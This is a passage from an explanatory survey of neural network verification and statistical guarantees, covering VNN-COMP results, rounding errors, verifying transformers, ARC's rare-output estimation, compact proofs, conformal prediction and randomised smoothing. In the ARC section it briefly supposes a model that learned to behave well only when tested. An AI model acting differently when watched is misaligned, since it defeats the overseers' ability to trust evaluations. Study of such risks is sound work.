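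The fastest tools now use linear relaxation rather than general logic. CROWN, published in 2018, propagates linear bounds backwards through a network. α-CROWN optimises the slopes of those bounds. When the tool splits the problem into cases, β-CROWN includes the constraints from each split in the bounds. These methods run on graphics processors, which can work on many subproblems at once. The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, won the field's yearly competition in 2025 and 2026.

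### What the competition measures

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) gives every tool the same questions on hardware of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout scores zero. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the winner answered 2,575 questions in the main track. That track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24 in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

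That average conceals large differences between tasks. The following results are for α,β-CROWN in 2026:

| Task | Parameters in each network | Time limit per question | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences for a chatbot filter | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
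| Traffic signs, with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, a well-known image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

Almost a third of the questions come from the sentence task, which has one of the smallest networks. The questions are also not a random sample of what engineers might need. Participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track and tune their tools to those benchmarks. However, the people who supplied several image benchmarks made the set harder by removing questions that a basic method could already answer. The 94% is therefore useful for comparing tools, but it does not estimate how often verification would succeed on a new network.

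Most of the image tasks use local robustness, but other tasks use different properties. One set of networks predicts how to run a power grid, and the tools must bound how badly the predictions could violate limits such as the capacity of a line. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 problems in this set. Networks that estimate the size of a database query must give a larger output for a larger input. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last, and these predictions must stay in an expected range when the sensor readings do.

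### When the verifier is wrong

Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 main track gave at least one answer the organisers counted as wrong. Agate, an unfinished tool, had the most, with 955, partly because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it wrote. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one. These counts include both invalid counterexamples, which waste an engineer's time, and false proofs, which are far more dangerous.

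The organisers probably miss some false proofs too, because they usually don't know the right answer and mark a proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. For example, SobolBox samples the network at many points and reports a property as proved when the outputs it found leave no room for a violation. Its developer describes these results as unsound. In 2026 the organisers still credited it with 204 proofs and counted only two of its answers as wrong, because most of the properties it guessed to be true were true.

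The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, while the overall winner reported 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed images for which they could find a counterexample, so the competition has almost no way to catch a false proof on this benchmark. Two other benchmarks address this weakness, one by including hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss, and the other by using networks built so that the correct answers are known in advance.

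Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI system that wrote the tool. Vibecheck answered 3,108 questions without a recorded error, which is a better record than most of the human-written tools have, but passing tests does not prove that it is correct. It would be better for each tool to output a certificate that a small independent program can check, which Ladner and colleagues list as a long-term goal for the competition. Until tools do so, the whole verifier remains part of the trusted base.

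### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, but computers round. In the 32-bit floating-point arithmetic that many networks use, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so then subtracting 16,777,216 leaves 0. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Different processors add the same numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

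Rounding can invalidate a proof in two ways. The verifier may round a bound down and approve a network whose true maximum is just above the limit. Or the bound may be correct for the network in exact arithmetic, but the running program rounds too and computes something slightly different. A verifier can avoid the first error by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down, as PyRAT does on CPUs.

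The second problem disrupted the 2025 competition. The organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another, so they scored the results twice. When Kaulen and colleagues accepted only exact violations, CORA, a tool from Munich, had two wrong answers and NNV, from Vanderbilt University, had none. When they also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, CORA had 20 wrong answers and NNV had 19. For 2026 the organisers chose one version of the software as the reference, and a counterexample can now overturn a proof only if it violates the property exactly in that version. This makes the scoring repeatable, but the reference software also rounds numbers, so a borderline property could still fail on a customer's chip.

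An engineer can protect against small discrepancies by proving a stricter limit than necessary, if the rounding error has a known bound. Verifying the code that actually runs is more thorough. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) supplies 912 pieces of C code with known verdicts, from single ReLUs to whole networks, for testing tools that attempt this.

### Why the cost grows

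Each unstable ReLU has two cases, so 30 of them can produce over a billion combinations. Good bounds let the tool discard most combinations without examining them, but no known method avoids this growth on every network. One VNN-COMP benchmark encodes logic puzzles as small ReLU networks, so that a property fails exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

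Trained networks are usually easier than this worst case, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard they are. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, but some of the properties to be proved about it involve changing a single pixel, which leaves most ReLUs stable. In another benchmark, the task is to determine whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable. The network has 275 parameters, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the benchmark's 68 true properties. A program called Relusplitter can rewrite a network to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove.

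Splitting the input ranges works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but is infeasible for a VGG16 image with 150,528 pixel values, because halving each range once would create 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ pieces. Tools for large networks therefore mostly split ReLUs. Their bounds get looser with depth because each layer's approximations feed into the next.

Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard tools must fit the network's weights and all the coefficients of the bounding lines on one processor. They adapt methods for training large models to split this data across several processors. This makes larger calculations possible, but it does not tighten the bounds or reduce the number of cases.

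### Training a network to be verifiable

Developers can make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. During training, they calculate bounds on the network's outputs and penalise it whenever those bounds allow a wrong answer. The resulting network has tighter bounds but is usually less accurate.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with a recent method of this type and tried to verify each on 10,000 test images. One network, for the ten-class CIFAR-10 photographs, classified 83.5% of the images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 66.0%, meaning that α,β-CROWN proved the network would still classify that share correctly if each colour value shifted by up to 2 steps out of 255. For shifts of up to 8 steps, another network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Ordinarily trained networks passed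 95% on CIFAR-10 years ago, so the loss of accuracy is severe, even for changes that a person would barely notice.

Slow verification also makes these networks hard to compare. A wider version of the first network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the wider network's images, even with 1,000 seconds for each, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. If most of the unanswered cases are robust, the wider network could be better on both measures.

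### Transformers and language models

Modern language models are transformers, whose attention layers set how much each token influences the others. These layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, then convert the results into weights that sum to one. This is harder to verify than a ReLU because linear bounds approximate products poorly and neither step can be split into two simple linear cases.

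The vision transformers in VNN-COMP are deliberately small, with only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. The networks classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and each pixel value may change by at most 1/255 of its range. Even so, the overall winner left 77 of 200 verification questions unanswered.

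The sentence task in VNN-COMP seems closer to a real use. It covers questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and requests for medical advice. A language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The verifier checks only the small network, so the language model's conversion remains an unproved assumption. For each sentence, the designers generated paraphrases and drew the smallest box that contains all their lists of numbers. The tools found misclassified points in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Some of those points may not correspond to any sentence, and a paraphrase the designers didn't generate may lie outside the box.

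Researchers have also begun to analyse language models. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for certifying that a model treats people fairly when someone replaces words with synonyms. The largest end-to-end attempt so far, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), is on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It bounds the model's behaviour when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly. By the paper's calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour, so a certificate at that scale does not cover any other sentence a user could type.

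The method's bounds for the whole model also depend on an approximation error, which it estimates by sampling and then multiplies by a safety factor. No counterexample appeared in 450 trials, but this is not a strict proof. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method took about 45 minutes per sample. It certified which token an attention head focuses on most in 41% of cases, while a search for counterexamples did not rule out a figure as high as 91%.

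Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, work with models of up to two billion parameters, but verify properties of individual layers and state that the tools do not yet scale to a full model. They also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. No verifier could prove robustness in those cases, because the property does not hold.

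Some openly available models have a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small. They also generate thousands of tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next, whereas the GPT-2 work certifies a single prediction. Verification of language models has reached only the second maturity level, which means it has been shown on small examples, and only for extremely narrow properties. Randomised smoothing, which averages a network's answers over noisy copies of the input, can handle larger networks, but its guarantee is statistical. Researchers are also trying to shorten proofs by using what they know about a network's internal workings.

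### How little local robustness covers

Researchers became interested in robustness after Szegedy and colleagues discovered that even very accurate networks could change their answer when someone altered an image too slightly for a person to notice, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recounts. Robustness is also convenient to specify. It only requires that two nearly identical images get the same label, so nobody has to write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like.

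A network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust but useless. Certified accuracy excludes such networks by also requiring the correct label, so it can be measured only on images that people have already labeled. The proof for each test image is exact, but any claim about future images is an estimate from the test sample, and it fails if conditions change.

The regions are also very small. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a robot recognises objects indoors, and the verifier has to allow for camera movements of about 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 properties, but a robot that rolls forward one centimetre moves its camera about a thousand times as far as the proofs cover.

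A local proof covers only small changes to a given input, which is a narrow part of reliability, and most of the failures that worry people about language models lie outside it. For example, a model passes a robustness check even if it gives dangerous advice in reply to a question and every slight variation of it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that certification of transformers has concentrated on adversarial robustness rather than on the probability of rare unsafe outputs.

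The ACAS Xu properties are much more informative because they specify what the network should do across wide ranges of real encounters. Engineers can write such properties when a network has a few inputs with clear physical meanings. For images and text, they would first need a mathematical description of which inputs can occur and what each one means, and verification tools do not supply one.

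## Using a network's internal workings to bound its behaviour

Most of the tools in the last section use a network's weights but don't rely on any understanding of what the network has learned to do. Someone who understands how it reaches its answers may be able to write a shorter proof that covers all inputs, rather than small regions around a few. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to gain this understanding by working out which algorithm a trained network runs.

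### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the idea on networks small enough to check on every possible input. They trained 151 transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers aimed to prove a lower bound on that accuracy.

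The simplest proof runs the network on every input. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the list multiplies that count by roughly 64.

To find a shorter proof, the researchers worked out the network's algorithm. The network's attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, so the largest dominates. The network then copies whatever it attended to. The order of the numbers has little effect.

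Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that handles certain simple lists correctly must also handle mixtures of them. For the list 5, 2, 9, 7, the proof only has to cover lists made up of the largest number (9), the last number (7) and at most one of the others, each in its least favourable order. This takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than checking every possible list, and guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy.

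An even shorter proof groups all numbers well below the largest and treats each as if it were the most harmful of them. It takes about two million operations but guarantees only 70% accuracy. The networks' actual accuracy is unchanged, but the bound is lower because the proof has to assume the worst case for everything it leaves out.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found the same trade-off between length and tightness. They also found that proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds when the network matched their simplified description more closely. The tightness of a bound can therefore be used to judge an explanation of a network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose, citing follow-up work by Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025).

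The main obstacle is that small errors add up. Suppose a simplified description of a network leaves 10,000 errors, each at most 0.001 in either direction. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1 or less. But a proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless it shows why the errors don't all add up in the same direction, and later layers can magnify the difference. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the attention matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting bound was useless.

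This happened in a network with only one layer, and researchers have so far shown compact proofs only on small examples.

### Estimates that can be revised

Gross and colleagues suggest estimating what the errors would typically add up to, instead of bounding the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has built its research programme on this idea. A heuristic argument treats quantities as independent unless there is a known reason why they are not, and yields a best estimate that people revise when they learn of such a reason. The estimate is not a formal guarantee, because an overlooked connection can make it wrong by any amount.

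The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate how often a model's output would be catastrophic, given a description of the inputs it will receive and a detector that classifies each output. Its *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which the detector raises an alarm only if three conditions hold, each of which is true for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this probability directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately. If somebody then discovered that the first two conditions always occur together, the estimate would rise a millionfold, to 10⁻¹².

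The method also doesn't generalise from test results alone. Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1, a rough analysis of its structure predicts an average near 0, and a hundred test inputs all give 1. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is close to 1. ARC's estimator would count those hundred inputs as 1 and leave its estimate for all the others unchanged until it received a structural reason to change it. This makes sense for a model that may have learned to behave well when tested, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

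ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that such an estimator, given a suitable explanation of the network, can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. The conjecture is not fully precise because ARC has not formally defined the "mechanistic" reasoning it requires.

### Estimating very rare outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested early versions of these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal digits, and asked how often a network would choose a particular token next. They used 4.3 billion runs to measure the tokens' true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could then use only 65,536 runs to estimate these probabilities.

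Importance sampling methods search for inputs that favour the rare token, then correct for having chosen them deliberately. The other group of methods extrapolates from the network's internal activity. The better method in this group records the network's state just before the output for many inputs and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent, so it can combine any first part with any second, turning 65,536 recorded states into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

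Both groups of methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which may be impossible if the failure is well hidden, so ARC remained more interested in extrapolation.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that uncorrelated parts need not be independent, and they find that the extrapolation method tends to overestimate rare probabilities. They also note that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Their method approaches the rare event in stages. For example, if one state in ten passes each of nine stages, the final probability is one in a billion. The staged method was often more accurate when errors in both directions counted equally, but the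 extrapolation method could score better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, which is relevant to safety checks because underestimating is usually the worse error there.

### Networks with random weights

After the language-model experiments, ARC's researchers moved to simpler networks, as described in the FAR.AI talk *Low probability estimation*. Their main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network without attention. The ones in this paper have random weights, like networks before training.

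The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes that distribution, without running the network on any input. This resembles the bound propagation of the last section, but it tracks which values are likely instead of strict limits. It does so using averages, measures of how pairs of neurons vary together, and higher-order terms that describe departures from a bell curve. Tracking more terms takes more computation but reduces the error in wide enough networks.

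For a network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 330,000 weights, the best versions sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. The advantage was greater for rare events. With enough computation for 5,695 runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below 1 in 5,695. Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities a hundred times lower than that with a typical error below 30%.

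They also proved that, for any fixed depth and sufficiently demanding accuracy targets, the algorithm's advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, whereas the experiments mostly used ReLUs. It bounds the average error over random choices of weights, so it doesn't guarantee a small error for any particular network. The most detailed version of the algorithm already did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. The advantage is measured in arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

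Training is a much bigger obstacle because it can make a few specific higher-order terms important, and the algorithm would need to know which ones to track. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, some kind of "advice", updated at each training step, might supply this information. ARC has reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only one layer is trained. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in an estimate.

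If the method worked on trained models, developers could train a model directly to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe, even if no catastrophe had appeared in a test. Wu and colleagues used such estimates to train a network with layers of eight neurons to imitate a random network with layers of 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The case for using the method on advanced models is still only theoretical.

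### Turning a network into code

If researchers could replace a network with an equivalent program, they could verify the program with ordinary tools. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a system that Max Tegmark's group built to make this replacement automatically. MIPS works on recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and update an internal state after each.

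MIPS first looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights and looks for patterns in its internal states. In a network that adds binary numbers, the states form four tight clusters, which represent two bits, the digit to write down and the digit to carry. MIPS makes a table of how each state and input lead to the next state, then searches for short formulas that reproduce the table. The result is a few lines of Python that add numbers by carrying.

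The researchers then used Dafny, a language for verified programming, to prove that this program correctly adds any binary numbers. They did this step by hand. The proof covers the Python program, not the network, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the program instead.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, all of them simple, such as adding the last five numbers in a list. The researchers had already excluded tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly. The networks were tiny, with internal states of at most 81 numbers. MIPS failed when the states were too noisy to sort into clean clusters, or when a network stored information as continuous quantities rather than bits or whole numbers. Both problems are likely to be much worse in a language model. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the same tasks from examples, and AI systems have since become far better at programming. When people can specify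 what they want, it is now more practical to ask an AI for a program and a proof than to extract the program from a network.

### Networks built to be readable

Developers can also train a network to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

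The researchers chose 20 simple tasks and, for each, removed every part of the network that the task did not need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. One circuit, with just nine connections, determines whether text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end.

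Understanding a circuit can reveal how it will fail. One circuit measures how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The prediction held, and long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

For a given total size, making a model sparser makes it easier to read but worsens its predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ones. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many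 individual weights in sparse models can be explained on their own, which was not true of ordinary models.

None of these circuits comes with a proof. To test a circuit, Gao and colleagues froze the rest of the network at its average values, but a proof would have to hold for the worst values. Sparse networks should still be good candidates for compact proofs, because errors can spread through fewer connections.

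### Whether frontier models have an explanation

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why the errors inside a network don't accumulate. If so, a frontier model with a trillion parameters may have no compact proof, and perhaps no explanation much simpler than the model itself.

ARC replies that an explanation could be as large as the network and written in a formal language that only an algorithm uses. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director separates two bets. The first is that every surprising regularity in a computation has an explanation. The director considers this very likely because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found such explanations eventually. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was. The director puts the chance of this below 50%, and gives ARC about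 a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt the second bet. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its outputs. If training scrambled a network in this way, nobody could feasibly explain its behaviour by studying the finished weights. ARC therefore wants to build the explanation during training, as the network's structure forms. It hopes this would take no more compute than the training itself, so the total would at most roughly double.

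This answers the objection about length well, but it makes the result harder to trust. People could not read the explanation, and ARC does not require the estimator to check that it is true. Wu and Hilton could compare their estimates with 4.3 billion real runs, but nobody can run a network enough times to check a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. To trust such an estimate, we would need a theorem about the method's accuracy on trained networks, and ARC has proved one only for random networks.

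## Statistical guarantees from sampled data

Statistical methods can bound the error rate of a model of any size because they require only a sample of cases with known correct answers, not an understanding of how the model works. However, their guarantees allow some failures, and most hold only while new cases resemble the sample.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Suppose a hospital has a model that looks at photographs of rashes and assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis. The hospital and its figures are invented. The doctors want the set to contain the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time, so the permitted error rate, α, is 0.1. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*,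 describe the procedure:

1. Collect *n* correctly diagnosed cases that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration cases, and the hospital has 99.
2. Score each case by how badly the model did, using one minus the probability it gave to the true diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85.
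4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis that scores no higher than the threshold, which here means every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a new patient a 55% chance of eczema, 30% of psoriasis and 10% of a fungal infection, the set contains eczema and psoriasis.

The guarantee is P(true answer in the set) ≥ 1 − α. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the data carries no information. The score of the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The set contains the true diagnosis if its score is in the first 90 places, which has a probability of 90%.

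This argument works for any model, though a poor one produces large sets, which are less useful. The guarantee also holds for a small sample, but a small sample cannot support a strict limit, because the set has to include every possible answer if α is below 1/(*n* + 1). Guaranteeing an error rate of one in a billion would therefore take about a billion labelled cases. As with the 3/*n* rule, the number of cases needed grows in inverse proportion to the error rate.

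The 90% is an average over patients. Suppose nine in ten of the hospital's patients have light skin and their sets are right 95% of the time, while the sets for patients with dark skin are right only 45% of the time. The average is still 90%, so the guarantee holds. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple procedure above tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy groups too often. The hospital could calibrate separately for each group, but it would need to know which groups matter and have enough labelled cases from each.

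The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration cases, a hospital's true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, and its doctors cannot tell in which direction.

### Withholding doubtful answers

A list of every plausible essay would be useless, so researchers working on language models usually withhold or trim answers instead. They use conformal risk control, which *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) summarises and then extends. The user chooses a loss, such as 1 for showing a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and a setting that controls how cautious the system is. The method picks the least cautious value that keeps the average loss within α across the calibration cases and one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. Standard conformal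 risk control requires that more caution never increases the loss.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, applied this to Qwen3-8B, a small open model they had trained to solve competition maths problems within a fixed number of tokens. They measured the model's uncertainty by how low a probability it had assigned to the least likely tenth of the tokens in its answer, and withheld answers whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. They set the limit at 6.5% and calibrated separately for each set of problems. For Omni-MATH, the harder set, they had 300 calibration problems, so the threshold could let through at most 18 wrong calibration answers.

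| Problems and token limit | Wrong answers shown, before and after | Right answers shown, before and after | Share of shown answers that are wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, 4,000 | 18.9% → 7.1% | 41.4% → 33.9% | 17% |
| DAPO, 8,000 | 26.4% → 5.9% | 57.5% → 39.1% | 13% |
| Omni-MATH, 4,000 | 30.3% → 5.8% | 29.3% → 16.7% | 26% |
| Omni-MATH, 8,000 | 41.8% → 6.5% | 38.8% → 18.0% | 27% |

The guarantee concerns the average over many samples, so the 7.1% in the first row does not violate it. When Chen and Li split the same problems in 2,000 different ways, the average was 6.41%.

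The last column is more worrying. On Omni-MATH, the method discarded around half of the correct answers, and about a quarter of the answers it showed were wrong. The 6.5% limit doesn't prevent this because it applies to all problems, including those for which the user sees no answer. A stricter method bounds the error rate among the answers shown, but on Omni-MATH it could issue only 3 of 72 possible certificates, all for a limit of 30%.

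Some of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose a model answers a share μ of questions wrongly and the user wants an error rate of at most α among the answers shown. Even a system that withheld only wrong answers would have to withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all answers. This minimum is lower for more accurate models. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates it for models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. With a 10% limit on errors, the minimum is 15.6% for the largest model, whose average error was 24% at picking out names in news text, and 35.6% for the smallest, whose error was 42%.

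### Trimming false claims

For longer answers, a system can remove every claim that a second model rates below a confidence threshold. For each calibration answer, researchers find the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are true, then choose among these thresholds as in conformal prediction. This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, all the claims left in a new answer are true, counting an empty answer as true.

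*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) tested trimming on 500 maths problems with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Once at least 60% of answers had to be free of false claims, trimming left very many solutions incomplete, because a proof that loses one step may no longer reach its conclusion. The paper's alternative draws 20 complete answers, discards those with low overall confidence, and either picks one of the rest or declines to answer. It has the same kind of guarantee and produced more complete solutions at strict targets. For biographies, however, an AI judge preferred trimmed answers to refusals.

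### Randomised smoothing

Conformal methods bound errors on ordinary inputs. Randomised smoothing protects a classifier against small, deliberate changes to one input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of an image, add random noise to every pixel of each copy, classify them all and take the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the winning class gets a share *p* of the votes, no change to the original image smaller than

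R = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. For *p* = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius R is about 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that could have produced the vote. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the winning class loses votes fastest when the classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. In that case, a shift of distance *d* reduces the winner's share from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ), which stays above one half as long as *d* is less than R. The proof requires no assumptions about the network, so it applies to networks far too large for exact verification.

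The radius measures total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, where each value runs from 0 to 1. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel value from black to white or shift each of 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over a photograph with 150,528 values shifts each value by less than one step.

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower bound for it from 100,000 noisy copies. This leaves a chance of at most 0.1% that a certificate is wrong. Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds. An uncertified prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

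Noise also makes images harder to recognise. The network Cohen and colleagues used normally classifies about 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed version got 67% right, and 49% were both classified correctly and certified to a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, it got 44% right, and only 12% were certified to a radius of 3.

Later methods remove most of the noise with an image-generating model before classifying each copy. This raises certified accuracy, but *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) criticizes the amount of computation required and proposes a method that needs less. Imperfect denoising also produces images that differ from the classifier's training data. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) improved the results by training the classifier on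 the worst denoising errors.

### When new cases differ from the sample

If the share of patients with dark skin in the hospital example rises from 10% to 30%, the average coverage falls from 90% to 80%, even though the model and the threshold stay the same. This change in the patient mix is a distribution shift, and it breaks exchangeability.

Such failures are common in experiments. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, the error exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. When Chen and Li reused the threshold from DAPO on Omni-MATH, a smaller model answered 9.8% of the problems incorrectly, above the limit of 6.5%. Recalibrating on 300 Omni-MATH problems reduced this to 3.7%. Recalibration works well if somebody notices the shift and can label new cases.

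Researchers have also weakened the assumption. If the mix of patients changes but the right diagnosis for any given photograph does not, the hospital can weight its old cases. Each case with dark skin would count three times, because such patients are now three times as common, and each case with light skin would count about 0.78 times. This restores the guarantee only if the weights are correct. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) allows for a range of possible weights, but its predictions become less precise as the shift grows. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) states that most such methods require advance knowledge of the kind of shift to expect.

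Adaptive methods instead change the threshold after each answer, using feedback on whether that answer was right. In Kotte's tests, they also missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. But the update rule printed in the paper makes the system less cautious after an error, when it should become more cautious, so this result is weak evidence against adaptation in general.

An AI system can also cause a shift, because a newly trained version acts differently from the old one. Developers can calculate how much more likely the new version is to take each action. Prinster and colleagues cap this ratio, using records from a safe older version to choose the highest cap that keeps the expected loss within the limit α. Their theorem allows the expected loss to exceed α slightly and requires that the tasks do not change. In one experiment, a model designed artificial sequences that imitate biological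 molecules. The cap kept violations of the rules for a valid sequence under control, whereas without it more than 80% of the designs soon broke them.

A smoothing certificate is less affected by distribution shift, because the operator generates the noise and the certified radius does not depend on where the image came from. But the certified label may be wrong, and accuracy can drop on new kinds of images.

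### Deliberate attack

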